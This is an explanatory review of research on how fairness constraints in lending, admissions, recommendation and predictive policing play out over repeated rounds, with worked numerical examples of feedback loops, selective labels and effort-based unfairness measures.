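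An institution that selects everyone qualified and nobody else will select more people from the better-qualified group. To reach demographic parity, it can turn away qualified people from that group, which Mouzannar and colleagues call under-acceptance, or take unqualified people from the other, which they call over-acceptance. It chooses whichever reduces its utility less. If it gains 1 unit of utility from each qualified person it selects and loses 4 from each unqualified one, it chooses over-acceptance only when the better-qualified group makes up more than 80% of the population.

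The choice decides where the two groups from the earlier example end up, starting from 45% and 55%.

| Policy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Select exactly the qualified | 33% | 60% |
| Demographic parity by under-acceptance | 33% | 33% |
| Demographic parity by over-acceptance | 60% | 60% |

Under-acceptance cuts B's selection rate to 45%, below the tipping point, and B falls to A's level. Over-acceptance raises A's selection rate to 55%. A round later, 52.5% of A is qualified, and the institution could drop the constraint without A falling back.

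The theorems assume that qualified people are at least as likely to be qualified next time as unqualified people are, which Mouzannar and colleagues call status quo bias. Under this assumption, under-acceptance leads the groups to equal qualification rates from almost any starting point, but the institution ends up no better off than without the constraint, and possibly worse off. Over-acceptance doesn't guarantee equality, but if it does produce it, the institution does at least as well in the long run as it would without the constraint, because the population is at least as qualified.

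The missing guarantee matters because g₀ may behave differently than it did in the example, where it responded to the total number of people selected. If it responded only to the number of *qualified* people selected, the ten extra places would not help A, which would fall to one third while the institution kept selecting equal shares. Critics of affirmative action go further with the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that admitting unqualified people can reduce the number who become qualified. Whether they are right depends on the shapes of g₀ and g₁, which the theory does not specify.

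The one-round lending model and the example above seem to conflict over small disadvantaged groups because they make different assumptions about what happens to an unqualified person who is selected. In the lending model, she probably defaults and her credit score falls. A small disadvantaged group is therefore the dangerous case, since the bank can over-lend to it at little cost. In the example above, a small disadvantaged group also leads to over-acceptance, but this is the more hopeful of the two routes because selecting an unqualified person improves her group's prospects.

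When the groups would converge without any constraint, under-acceptance preserves equality but may leave the institution worse off. Over-acceptance can destroy that equality, but it can also make up for the losses it causes if the groups would otherwise converge slowly and the constraint speeds them up enough.

Mouzannar and colleagues allow that q may change because different people are applying, even if no one's qualifications have changed. An institution that sees only its applicants cannot easily distinguish this from a real change in qualifications, and only the latter would count as social equality.

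### When acceptance helps, and when it discourages

The decision-maker in that model can see who is qualified. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* Their decision-maker sees only a feature such as a credit score and applies a threshold that it recalculates each round. They also let the groups respond differently to the same decision.

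A person's chance of being qualified next round depends on whether she is qualified now and whether she is accepted. Suppose acceptance raises an unqualified person's chance from 0.1 to 0.5 and a qualified person's from 0.5 to 0.9. If the decision-maker accepts 20% of the unqualified and 70% of the qualified, then

g₀ = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

g₁ = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78

and the equilibrium for those acceptance rates is 0.18/0.40, or 45%. A looser cut-off that accepts 30% and 80% raises it to 55%. Zhang and colleagues call this the leg-up effect. Now reverse the numbers, so that accepted people relax and rejected people try harder. The stricter cut-off gives 52.5% and the looser one 47.5%. This is the lack-of-motivation effect.

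The same fairness rule can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on how acceptance affects people. Suppose the groups' scores reflect qualification equally well, but one group finds it harder to become or stay qualified. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both shift acceptances towards that group. If being accepted mainly helps people become or stay qualified, both criteria narrow the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged. If it mainly reduces their motivation to do so, neither criterion narrows the gap and both can widen it. The disadvantaged group does not overtake the other in either case.

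The groups may respond identically to decisions while unqualified people score lower in one group than in the other. In that case, with a leg-up effect and a large enough gain from each qualified person accepted, equal opportunity always narrows the gap. Demographic parity either narrows it or reverses which group is behind. The table shows three of the cases that Zhang and colleagues randomly generated to check their theorems. The last three columns give the long-run gap in qualified shares, in percentage points.

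| How the groups differ | Effect of acceptance | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to decisions | Lack of motivation | 18.5 | 21.1 | 28.0 |
| Response to decisions | Leg-up | 61.3 | 48.7 | 36.1 |
| Scores of the unqualified | Leg-up | 26.4 | 17.4 | 0.2 |

Demographic parity has the largest effect in every row, whether helpful or harmful. If two groups would have become equal without a fairness criterion, imposing either one makes them unequal whenever the groups' scores reflect qualification differently.

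These comparisons require a single equilibrium, so they don't cover the tipping points in the previous example. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee a single equilibrium when decisions have only a limited influence on qualification, but the population may never reach it. They found this when they ran the model on COMPAS data, records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. There, a higher predicted risk makes a defendant more likely to be jailed. When they assumed that jailing people makes them less likely to reoffend later, the reoffending rate oscillated in 29% of cases. A high rate led to more jailing, which lowered the rate, and the lower rate led to less jailing, which raised it again. Mouzannar and colleagues avoid such jumps by letting populations change continuously, arguing that societies change slowly. For example, the share of American adults with a bachelor's degree rose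 from 13% of men and 8% of women in 1967 to 32% and 33% in 2015.

Changing the cut-offs can't always make the groups equally qualified. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, rejecting everyone would leave one group 44% qualified, and accepting everyone would bring it to 83%. The figures for the other group are 17% and 63%. Separate cut-offs could bring both groups to the same level, but only between 44% and 63%. If the ranges didn't overlap, no cut-offs could make the groups equal. Raising any of the four transition probabilities, for example by training borrowers, always raises a group's equilibrium qualification rate.

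Zhang and colleagues also ran the model on the FICO data, where the initial repayment rates were 34% for Black people and 76% for white people. They assumed a leg-up effect. When both groups responded identically, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity was less reliable, and its results depended heavily on how often rejected borrowers who could have repaid stayed able to repay. When the researchers gave Black borrowers worse transition probabilities, the gap grew.

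None of those probabilities came from the data. Zhang and colleagues concede that they are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion. Palit and colleagues explain that more credit records of the same kind wouldn't help, because a static dataset covers only one moment under one acceptance rule. Estimating how people respond requires repeated decisions and some variation in the rule.

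### A hundred rounds of lending

In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds of the lending problem from the one-round model. Srinivasan (2020) describes the software they used for a general audience in *ML-fairness-gym*. Two groups start with different credit scores. In each round, a customer applies, the bank sees her score and group and decides whether to lend, and a loan then changes her score as in that model. One bank maximizes profit, and another does so subject to equal opportunity.

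The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximizing bank would have. More of that group's borrowers defaulted, and the credit gap grew wider than under the profit-maximizing bank. But the group received many more loans. Srinivasan leaves open which bank treated the group better, because the answer depends on whether welfare means credit scores or access to credit.

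The bank also equalised true positive rates at every step, yet the rates over the whole run were unequal. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of January and February approvals, except that here the bank's own lending changes how many qualified applicants each group has. A regulator who checks each round separately could therefore miss an inequality that the rule helped to create.

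Over many rounds of lending, small differences in starting credit scores can become large ones, even if the bank treats all borrowers the same. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) rebuilt this environment with seven credit levels, whose repayment probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.9. Suppose that a repayment moves a borrower up one level and a default moves her down one. For a borrower with an even chance of repaying, the expected change from a single loan is zero, so a one-step analysis finds no effect. But if the bank keeps lending to her, she has a 45% chance of reaching the top level before the bottom one. A borrower who starts one level higher has a 72% chance, and one who starts one level lower has an 18% chance. The gaps are this large because each move up raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan, and each move down lowers it.

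This mechanism depends on the score accurately measuring the chance of repayment. As the 2024 paper points out, the model leaves out people whose scores are low only because they have a short credit history. A loan might mainly reveal that they could already repay. The results also depend on the penalty for default. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, a defaulter's wealth stays the same, so extra lending can never make a group poorer. *ML-fairness-gym*'s developers cautioned that its environments are not meant to be very realistic and that the best policies in them may not work elsewhere, according to VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions*. Varying the assumptions to see which ones change the result is a partial remedy. *FairSense* (2025) does this for a lending system and finds that long-term fairness depends on both the bank's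 payoffs and the fairness rule it follows.

### Groups that start out equal

All the gaps so far began with some difference between the groups. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* models two groups without one. The groups are equal in size and contain "high" and "low" types, and a college has places for a fraction α of the whole population. The college admits high types first and treats the groups alike. A student who attends becomes or remains a high type with probability p. A rejected high type remains one with a smaller probability, and a rejected low type stays low.

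On average, each group settles at a high-type share of αp, which is 27% when the college has places for 30% of the population (α = 0.3) and p = 0.9. But students succeed or fail at random, so the gap between the groups keeps growing and shrinking. When each group had about ten members and the college had places for a tenth of the population, the largest gap in 100 generations was close to the maximum, where one group has every high type. With groups of about 100, the largest gap was around half the maximum, and in very large groups it almost disappeared. Chance alone therefore matters more for promotions in a small firm or a fellowship with a few winners than for university admissions.

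Even a temporary gap can last a long time, and it lasts longer the more reliably college secures a person's position. Near equilibrium, the model's equations imply that an accidental lead halves in about five generations if p is 0.9 and in about 48 if p is 0.99.

The second version of the model adds an affinity advantage. Rejected members of whichever group is ahead get a small extra chance of being high types, for instance because successful people in their group help them find work. An extra chance of 3 percentage points is enough to make the separation last. Solving the equations with p = 0.9, places for 30% of the population, and no other way for rejected people to be high types gives shares of about 35% and 20%. At 15 points, the trailing group disappears from the college. This threshold is 2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α), where α is the share of the population the college has room for, so it depends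 strongly on how scarce places are. If the college had room for only a tenth of the population, the threshold would be 2.5 points.

These results describe averages, so in small groups chance could still put the other group ahead. The paper also reports a simulation with continuous ability scores and 500 people in each group. Without an affinity advantage, each group received about half the places in the long run. With a small advantage, the leading group took about 60%, and with a larger one often more than 70%. The paper predicts the same pattern if abilities tend to move back towards the average with each generation. Its simulation doesn't test this, because children inherit their parents' full ability plus random noise, so nothing pulls a group that has moved ahead back towards the other.

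## What if rejected people leave, or their outcomes are never seen?

Gaps between groups can grow even if nobody becomes more or less qualified. People whom a system serves badly may stop using it, and an institution often learns nothing more about the people it rejects. Either way, the institution's next model is trained on a population that its last model helped to select. The models of repeated decisions mostly assumed that everyone returns for the next round and that the institution sees every outcome.

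### A group that shrinks because the product works badly for it

The earlier feedback loop, in which a speech recogniser loses its non-native speakers, can start with how companies usually train such products. They minimise the average error over all users, and a small group contributes little to that average, so the model fits it worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this loop with an update rule for each group:

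next users = current users × retention rate + new users

The retention rate falls as the group's loss rises, where loss is a measure of how badly the model performs for a person.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, the recogniser has a single setting θ, which works perfectly for group A at 0 and for group B at 1. The share of a group that quits each round is the squared distance between θ and the group's ideal setting. To minimise average loss, the company sets θ equal to B's share of users. If B makes up 60% of users, θ is 0.6, so 36% of A quits but 16% of B. Each round, 120 new users join from A and 100 from B.

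| Rounds completed | Users (A / B) | A's share of users | Share about to quit (A / B) | A's share if θ stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 / 600 | 40.0% | 36% / 16% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 376 / 604 | 38.4% | 38% / 15% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 353 / 615 | 36.5% | 40% / 13% | 45.9% |
| 3 | 331 / 633 | 34.3% | 43% / 12% | 48.0% |

Group A shrinks even though it has more newcomers and nobody's speech has changed. In the last column, the company keeps θ halfway between the groups, so a quarter of each group quits every round. A's share then rises towards 54.5%, its share of the newcomers.

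A group doesn't have to start out smaller for this to happen. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups with 1,000 users each, equal numbers of newcomers and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, the classifier shifted in favour of the other, and after 500 rounds the first group had almost disappeared. Equal treatment was an unstable equilibrium, which happens when a gain for one group harms the other enough and people are quick to leave.

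### Protecting the worst-off group without knowing who is in it

Setting θ to 0.5 minimises the loss of whichever group is worse off. A company can do this easily if it knows which group each user belongs to, but many online services don't. Hashimoto and colleagues use a method called distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the least favourable reweighting of its users, within a limit set by the smallest group the company wants to protect. In practice, training ignores everyone whose loss is below a threshold η and squares the excess for everyone else:

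minimise the average of max(loss − η, 0)²

With η at 0.4, a user with a loss of 0.3 adds nothing, one with a loss of 0.5 adds 0.01, and one with a loss of 0.9 adds 0.25. If the model serves a group badly, its members therefore dominate the training, even though nobody has identified them. The method puts an upper limit on the loss of every group above the chosen minimum size. If that limit stays low enough, no group falls below the minimum in later rounds. In the simulation with two equal groups, accuracy for the shrinking group collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs of ordinary training, while the robust method kept it at about 80%.

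The researchers also tested the method on people, using an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets from one of the two sets and said whether they would keep using the system. Among those given African-American English, the robust method raised the share who said they would stay from 70% to 85%, but it did slightly worse for the other group. However, the researchers assigned the dialects and simulated the later rounds, and the workers said what they intended to do after only one short task.

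Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans or admissions. The people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination, and the method cannot distinguish the two. It is also vulnerable to sabotage, since deliberately bad data can look like data from a badly served minority.

### Matching the criterion to the reason people leave

A company that does know its users' groups could impose a fairness criterion instead. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) show in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that the wrong criterion doesn't stop the loop. They tested using the same cut-off for every group, demographic parity, and equal false positive rates, which means that unqualified people are equally likely to be accepted whatever their group. Their analysis of equal true positive rates is essentially the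 same.

Each of these criteria ties the two groups' cut-offs together, but the decision-maker can still move the pair up or down. To minimise total errors, it moves them towards the cut-off that suits the larger group. The smaller group then suffers more errors, more of its members leave, and the next pair of cut-offs suits it even less. Under the paper's conditions, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. In the simulations, one group sometimes came to dominate even though the other had more newcomers. A small change in the number of newcomers could also greatly change the final mix of the two groups.

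If retention rates settle down, the final ratio of the groups is

A's users / B's users = (A's newcomers / B's newcomers) × (B's quit rate / A's quit rate)

If groups A and B gain equal numbers of newcomers but have quit rates of 50% and 10%, A ends up one-fifth the size of B. If people leave because of errors, a criterion that equalises the groups' losses also equalises their quit rates, and the user base keeps the same mix as the newcomers. But rejected loan applicants may leave because the bank refused them, whether or not they could have repaid. In that case demographic parity would be better, because it equalises refusal rates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision-maker rarely knows exactly why people leave.

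Equalizing losses can also leave the company with fewer users. In the speech example, moving θ to 0.5 raises B's initial quit rate from 16% to 25%, and after three rounds the company has 931 users instead of 964.

Recruitment can create the same loop without any training. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, consider a platform with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. A user in the first group has a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, compared with 50% in the second, and anyone who gets none leaves. Each user who leaves is replaced, and the chance that the replacement comes from a given group equals that group's current share of users. If the platform makes one decision about every user, the first group's expected share falls from 49.5% to 47%, and it keeps falling in later rounds.

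### Outcomes that nobody sees

When women stopped applying for loans in Palit and colleagues' simulator, the lender also stopped getting data about them. A lender also lacks outcomes for people who keep applying but are refused, because it sees outcomes only for those it approves. Such records are called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which formalised the problem in machine learning, uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Medicine has a much older version of the problem, because doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this version to work on verification bias in 1983.

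Suppose a lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, as before, and receives 100 applications at each of four scores.

| Score | Lender's estimate | True repayment rate | Loans made | Loans repaid | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 90% | 90% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 660 | 85% | 75% | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 620 | 70% | 85% | 0 | unknown | 70% |
| 580 | 60% | 60% | 0 | unknown | 60% |

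The lender was too optimistic about applicants at 660, and it learns this when 25 of them default. It was also too pessimistic about applicants at 620, but it can't discover that mistake because it rejects everyone below its cut-off. More years of data would not help, since they would contain no loans at 620 either. If one group has many members at that score, the mistake keeps them from getting credit indefinitely. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, call this censoring.

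A real lender would try to estimate repayment at 620 from repayment at higher scores, but this can fail too. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a lender that learns only from loans above an initial cut-off ends up with a worse rule than it could have had. In one of its simulations, very strict initial cut-offs led to rules that satisfied demographic parity but were useless to the lender. According to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), initial cut-offs of 650 or more had this effect no matter how much data the lender collected. A lender can also fail to find the best rule even when that rule is a simple cut-off. If its current model makes no mistakes on the people it accepts, the lender sees no reason to change it.

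Selective labels also make the rule hard to evaluate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the available data come from the system one is trying to improve. Fairness audits have a similar problem. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay, but the lender can identify such people only among those it approved, so the measured approval rate is 100% in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that an audit of accepted people alone can therefore miss a real gap. They also propose a learning algorithm for this situation.

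Chien and colleagues consider two remedies. Recourse gives refused applicants a way to change their features and be accepted. In random exploration, the lender approves some people it would normally refuse. Suppose the lender approves one in ten applicants at 620 until it has made 100 loans. It expects 70 repayments and gets about 85. If it gains 1 on each repayment and loses 4 on each default, it earns 25, whereas it would have lost 50 if its estimate had been right. Borrowers also bear some of the risk. At 580 the lender's low estimate is correct, and in the earlier lending model a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying loses points on average.

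### Why patrol records can run away from the crime rate

Police data have the same problem, because officers discover crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. The model has one officer and two areas, and each ball stands for a recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B.

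1. Each morning the police department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the department adds another ball of the same colour.
4. The next morning it draws from the updated urn.

Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so no one can ever tell from the records that the rates are equal.

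Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. Patrols in proportion to crime, which Ensign and colleagues take as the goal, would send the officer to B on 52.4% of days. In the model, the odds that the next ball added is black are 1.1 times the current ratio of black to red balls, because discoveries depend on both patrols and crime. B's share of patrols therefore tends to keep growing, and in the limit the officer always goes to B. This takes a very long time when the crime rates are so similar. On average, the ratio of black to red balls doubles only after the number of red balls has grown about a thousandfold.

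Residents also report crimes, and these reports reach the police wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6%. That is still too high, but much closer to 52.4% than to 100%.

To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues discard some of the discovered crimes. After finding a crime, the department draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two balls differ in colour. If 90% of the balls are red, it drops 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. If both areas have a crime rate of 10%, the daily chance of adding a red ball is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, and the chance of adding a black ball is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9. These are equal, so the extra patrols no longer produce extra records. When the crime rates differ, the ratio of red to black balls settles at the true ratio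 of the crime rates.

The correction changes only the data that go into a system, so a police department could use it with commercial software. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a program used by several American police forces, which assumes that a crime makes others nearby more likely. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California, the uncorrected program's patrols varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right ratio. But the correction assumes that an officer finds crimes at the true rate in every area. If officers search people more aggressively in one area, that area's records remain inflated.

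### A simulation of Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) tested the loop with many neighbourhoods and real crime records from Baltimore. Each simulation covered 300 days from January 2019. The study compared PredPol with hot spots policing, an older approach that sends officers to places with many past crimes. It modelled hot spots policing with two versions of a smoothed crime map, one using the last month of records and the other at least a year.

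Every day, the algorithm placed 40 or 400 officers, depending on the setting. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance. The next day's predictions used the detected crimes and, in half the settings, a random 40% of all crimes to represent residents' reports. The researchers tested each combination on all crimes and on aggravated assaults alone, which made eight settings, and ran each setting 20 times.

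Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by police share, and in six by police relative to crime. The trends were less favourable to PredPol, and on the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six settings.

| Number of settings (out of 8) in which | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
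|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy fell over time | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| policing became more unequal across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| the racial gap in police share grew | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| the racial gap in police relative to crime grew | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. With assault records, PredPol increasingly targeted Black neighbourhoods for patrols. With records of all crimes, it shifted towards White ones in most settings, unlike in an earlier simulation of Oakland by Lum and Isaac. Some of the shrinking gaps are also misleading, because they shrank as patrols moved away from the group that had received more of them at first, and with more time the gap could reopen in the other direction.

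Patrols became more concentrated in most settings, which supports the urn model's basic mechanism and extends it to hot spots policing. The results don't show one area receiving all the patrols. Real crime patterns shifted during the year, and residents' reports could draw officers to new places, so the bias sometimes eased before growing again. The study is a weak test of whether the loop operates in the real city, because the simulation assumes that more officers detect more crime, which is what drives the loop. It also treats police records as a complete and accurate account of crime, gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and ignores any effect of patrols on crime.

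### Have the people changed, or only the records?

The Oakland data show how far records can be from what they are supposed to measure. One area in Ensign and colleagues' simulation had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates based on a national health survey put daily drug use at 3.69 incidents in the first area and 2.36 in the second, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

An institution that sees only its own records can easily mistake one kind of change for another. Suppose a bank had 60 reliable borrowers from group A last year and has 30 this year. At least three things could explain the drop.

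| What happened to the other 30 | What an outside check would find | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| They lost the ability to repay | They default on other lenders' loans too | Training, or cheaper credit |
| They stopped applying | They still repay other lenders | Fixing whatever drove them away |
| The bank raised its cut-off and refused them | They repay if the bank approves them at random | A lower cut-off, and continued random approvals |

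The wrong remedy can waste money or do harm. If a bank never lends to people who can already repay, training them won't change its estimate of them. Lowering the cut-off for people who can no longer repay leads to the defaults described earlier. To choose the right remedy, the bank needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own lending decisions, such as a survey or a random sample of applicants.

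Delay can also turn an error in the records into a real difference. If being accepted helps people stay qualified, as in the leg-up effect, applicants whom the bank wrongly refuses this year are less likely to be able to repay next year. The bank's estimate may therefore have become correct by the time the bank tests it.

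## How much effort does a rule demand of each group, and whom do people imitate?

In the models of repeated decisions, the researchers chose the probabilities that people would become qualified or unqualified. Heidari and colleagues' 2019 model instead includes a reason for people to change. Each person looks at others who got better results from the decision-maker, works out how much effort it would take to become like them, and copies one of them if the gain is worth the effort. A rule can then be unfair because it demands more effort from one group than from another. It can also make the groups less alike, because their members copy different people.

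### Effort as a change of rank

Suppose a school predicts students' grades from features such as study time, and every student wants a higher prediction. If a student's features change from x to x′, the reward is the increase in benefit:

reward = b(x′) − b(x)

In the experiments the benefit b is simply the predicted grade, so a student whose prediction rises from 11 to 13 gets a reward of 2. For a feature like study time, where more is better, the effort of changing it is

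effort for one feature = max{0, Q(x′) − Q(x)}

Here Q is the rank of a value within the student's own group, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Total effort is the average over all features, and

utility = reward − effort

The idea of ranking people within their own group comes from the economist John Roemer's theory of equality of opportunity. If two groups differ in study time, Heidari and colleagues assume the difference is probably due to circumstances, such as having to work after school. A student's rank among people in similar circumstances is then a better guide to effort than the number of hours studied.

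Two students, one in group A and one in group B, each study 5 hours a week and are considering 10. In group B, 5 hours puts a student at rank 0.5 and 10 hours at rank 0.7. In group A, the ranks are 0.3 and 0.9. If study time is the only feature, the same five extra hours require an effort of 0.2 from the student in B and 0.6 from the student in A. With a reward of 0.4, the student in B gains 0.2 by changing and the student in A would lose 0.2, so only the student in B changes.

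The difference in rank is the share of a student's own group that lies between the two values. Suppose a student in group A is at rank 0.9 with 5 hours, and the few students above her study 20. Increasing her hours to 20 would count as an effort of only 0.1. In group B, where many students study between 5 and 20 hours, the same change might count as 0.7. By this formula, the change is easier in the group where hardly anyone has made it, which is the opposite of what Heidari and colleagues intended.

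Other kinds of features need other measures of effort. Changing category counts as a fixed amount of effort, and changing an immutable feature, such as race, counts as infinite effort.

### Three measures of effort unfairness

Heidari and colleagues propose three ways to compare groups.

| Measure | What is fixed in advance | What is compared between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded-effort | The most effort anyone will make | The average of the best rewards people can get |
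| Threshold-reward | The reward everyone should reach | The average of the least effort people need |
| Effort-reward | Nothing | The average of the highest utilities people can get |

Bounded-effort unfairness draws on behavioural economics, which holds that willpower is limited. Threshold-reward unfairness follows the economist Amartya Sen, who judged fairness by people's ability to reach valuable states of being.

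The first two measures can rank the same models differently depending on the level chosen. Suppose everyone has two people to copy, one at an effort of 0.2 and one at 0.5, and that two prediction models offer these rewards in grade points:

| | Reward for effort 0.2 (A / B) | Reward for effort 0.5 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 / 1 | 1.5 / 3 |
| Model Q | 1 / 2 | 3 / 3 |

Which model is fairer depends on how much effort people will make. If nobody will make an effort above 0.2, P treats the groups equally and Q favours B by 1 point. If people will go up to 0.5, Q treats the groups equally and P leaves A 1.5 points behind. The threshold-reward measure has the same problem, because its result depends on the target gain. If the target is 1.5 points, P is the fair model, because both groups need an effort of 0.5, whereas Q requires 0.5 from A and only 0.2 from B. If the target is 3 points,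 Q is the fair model, because nobody in A can reach it under P.

Effort-reward unfairness does not require choosing a level. The highest utility under P is 1 for A and 2.5 for B, while under Q it is 2.5 for both, so Q is fairer. But this calculation treats one grade point as equal to one full unit of effort. If a unit of effort counted as much as six grade points, nobody would gain anything by changing under P, so its gap would be zero. Under Q, people in B would still gain 0.8 and people in A would gain nothing, so P would be the fairer model.

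### Whom people copy

The psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory holds that people imitate those they see rewarded, and learn best from those they identify with. In the model, each person searches the whole dataset for the individual whose features would give them the highest utility, and adopts those features if that utility is positive. The student in group A who rejected 10 hours of study might therefore copy someone who studies 7 hours. If 7 hours is at rank 0.5 and brings a reward of 0.25, the student gains 0.05.

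Heidari and colleagues treat copying someone from another group as very hard, so people look for role models in their own group. People don't need to know how the prediction model works, because they can see who does well under it. Real people see only some of their peers, though, and would struggle to find the best person to copy among hundreds.

### Measuring how far apart the groups are

Once everyone has responded, Heidari and colleagues compare the new population with the old one. They use measures of segregation because the decision-maker may replace its model later, but the changes in people remain. They take the measures from a 1988 study of housing by the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton, and apply them to people's features instead of their addresses.

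Evenness concerns how the groups are spread across neighbourhoods. Here a neighbourhood consists of everyone whose features are closest to those of the same role model. The study measures unevenness with the Atkinson index. For equal numbers of men and women and the index's middle setting, it is

1 − (2 × average of √(p(1 − p)))²

where p is the share of women in each person's neighbourhood. If every neighbourhood is half women, the index is 0. If half the people live in neighbourhoods that are 80% women and half in neighbourhoods that are 20% women, it is 0.36. Complete separation gives 1.

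In housing, centralisation is the share of a minority group that lives near the city centre, which in many American cities was a declining area. In the student data, students are in the "centre" if their predicted grade is above the average of 11.94, so a higher share is good for the group.

A minority is clustered if its members are mostly close to one another. Two people at distance d have a closeness of e^(−d), which is 1 for identical people, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. The distance is the sum of the changes in rank needed to turn one person into the other, using whichever group's ranking makes the change harder.

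Heidari and colleagues use segregation as a warning sign, reasoning that unfairness usually comes with some separation between groups. But high segregation doesn't prove that a rule is unfair, because two groups may choose different skills out of preference.

### Two models with nearly the same errors

The experiment uses records of 649 students at two Portuguese secondary schools, whose final grades in Portuguese run from 0 to 20. Heidari and colleagues kept gender and the features that a student could in principle change, 23 in all. They trained a neural network, a linear regression and a decision tree on 454 of the records.

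The linear regression was unfair to men, to women, or to neither, depending on the reward threshold. Segregation rose or fell depending on the model and the measure. The three models also ranked differently under existing fairness measures than under effort-reward unfairness.

The clearest example compares two ridge regressions, which are linear models with a penalty that shrinks their weights. One used only features that people can change, while the other also used features such as parents' education and past failures.

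| | Changeable features only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.028 | 2.046 |
| Average error for women | 1.999 | 2.067 |
| Average error for men | 2.068 | 2.016 |
| Gap between the sexes in overestimates | 0.296 | 0.228 |
| Gap between the sexes in underestimates | 0.237 | 0.249 |
| Points gained per unit of study time | 1.60 | 0.41 |
| Effort-reward unfairness | 0.043 | 0.532 |

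An audit of errors would show little difference between these models, but their effort-reward unfairness differs by a factor of twelve. Heidari and colleagues attribute this to the models' weights. Studying more takes a student the same effort under either model, but the student gains about a quarter as much from it under the model with all features.

That explanation is incomplete. Smaller weights reduce the gains of both men and women, so the gap between them must also depend on how their features differ. The models also had different penalties, 0.1 for the first and 200 for the second, and a larger penalty shrinks the weights whatever features a model uses. The comparison shows that groups with equal errors can have unequal prospects, but not that using unchangeable features was the cause.

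The units also give effort little influence on the result. With 23 features, moving study time from the bottom of a group's ranking to the top adds 1/23, or about 0.04, to the measured effort. Apart from any fixed effort, even moving every ranked feature from bottom to top adds only 1, which equals one grade point on a scale of 20. "Effort-reward unfairness" here therefore mostly measures how many points each sex could gain. The larger gap, 0.532, is about half a grade point, while the models' predictions are off by about two points on average.

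### Why a stronger fairness constraint can backfire

Heidari and colleagues next trained linear regressions under a fairness constraint of adjustable strength, with women as the protected group. A weak constraint greatly reduced clustering after students had responded, but a strong one left the population more clustered than at the start. Evenness hardly changed, whatever the constraint's strength.

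Two effects may compete when a constraint gives some women better predictions. These women become role models for others, but they have less reason to improve. An invented example with one feature and three women at ranks 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 shows how the balance between the two effects can shift.

| Constraint | Benefits at ranks 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.9 | Woman at 0.2 | Woman at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.75 | Stays | Copies the woman at 0.9, gaining 0.05 |
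| Weak | 0.10 / 0.60 / 0.75 | Copies the woman at 0.5, gaining 0.20 | Stays |
| Strong | 0.50 / 0.60 / 0.75 | Stays | Stays |

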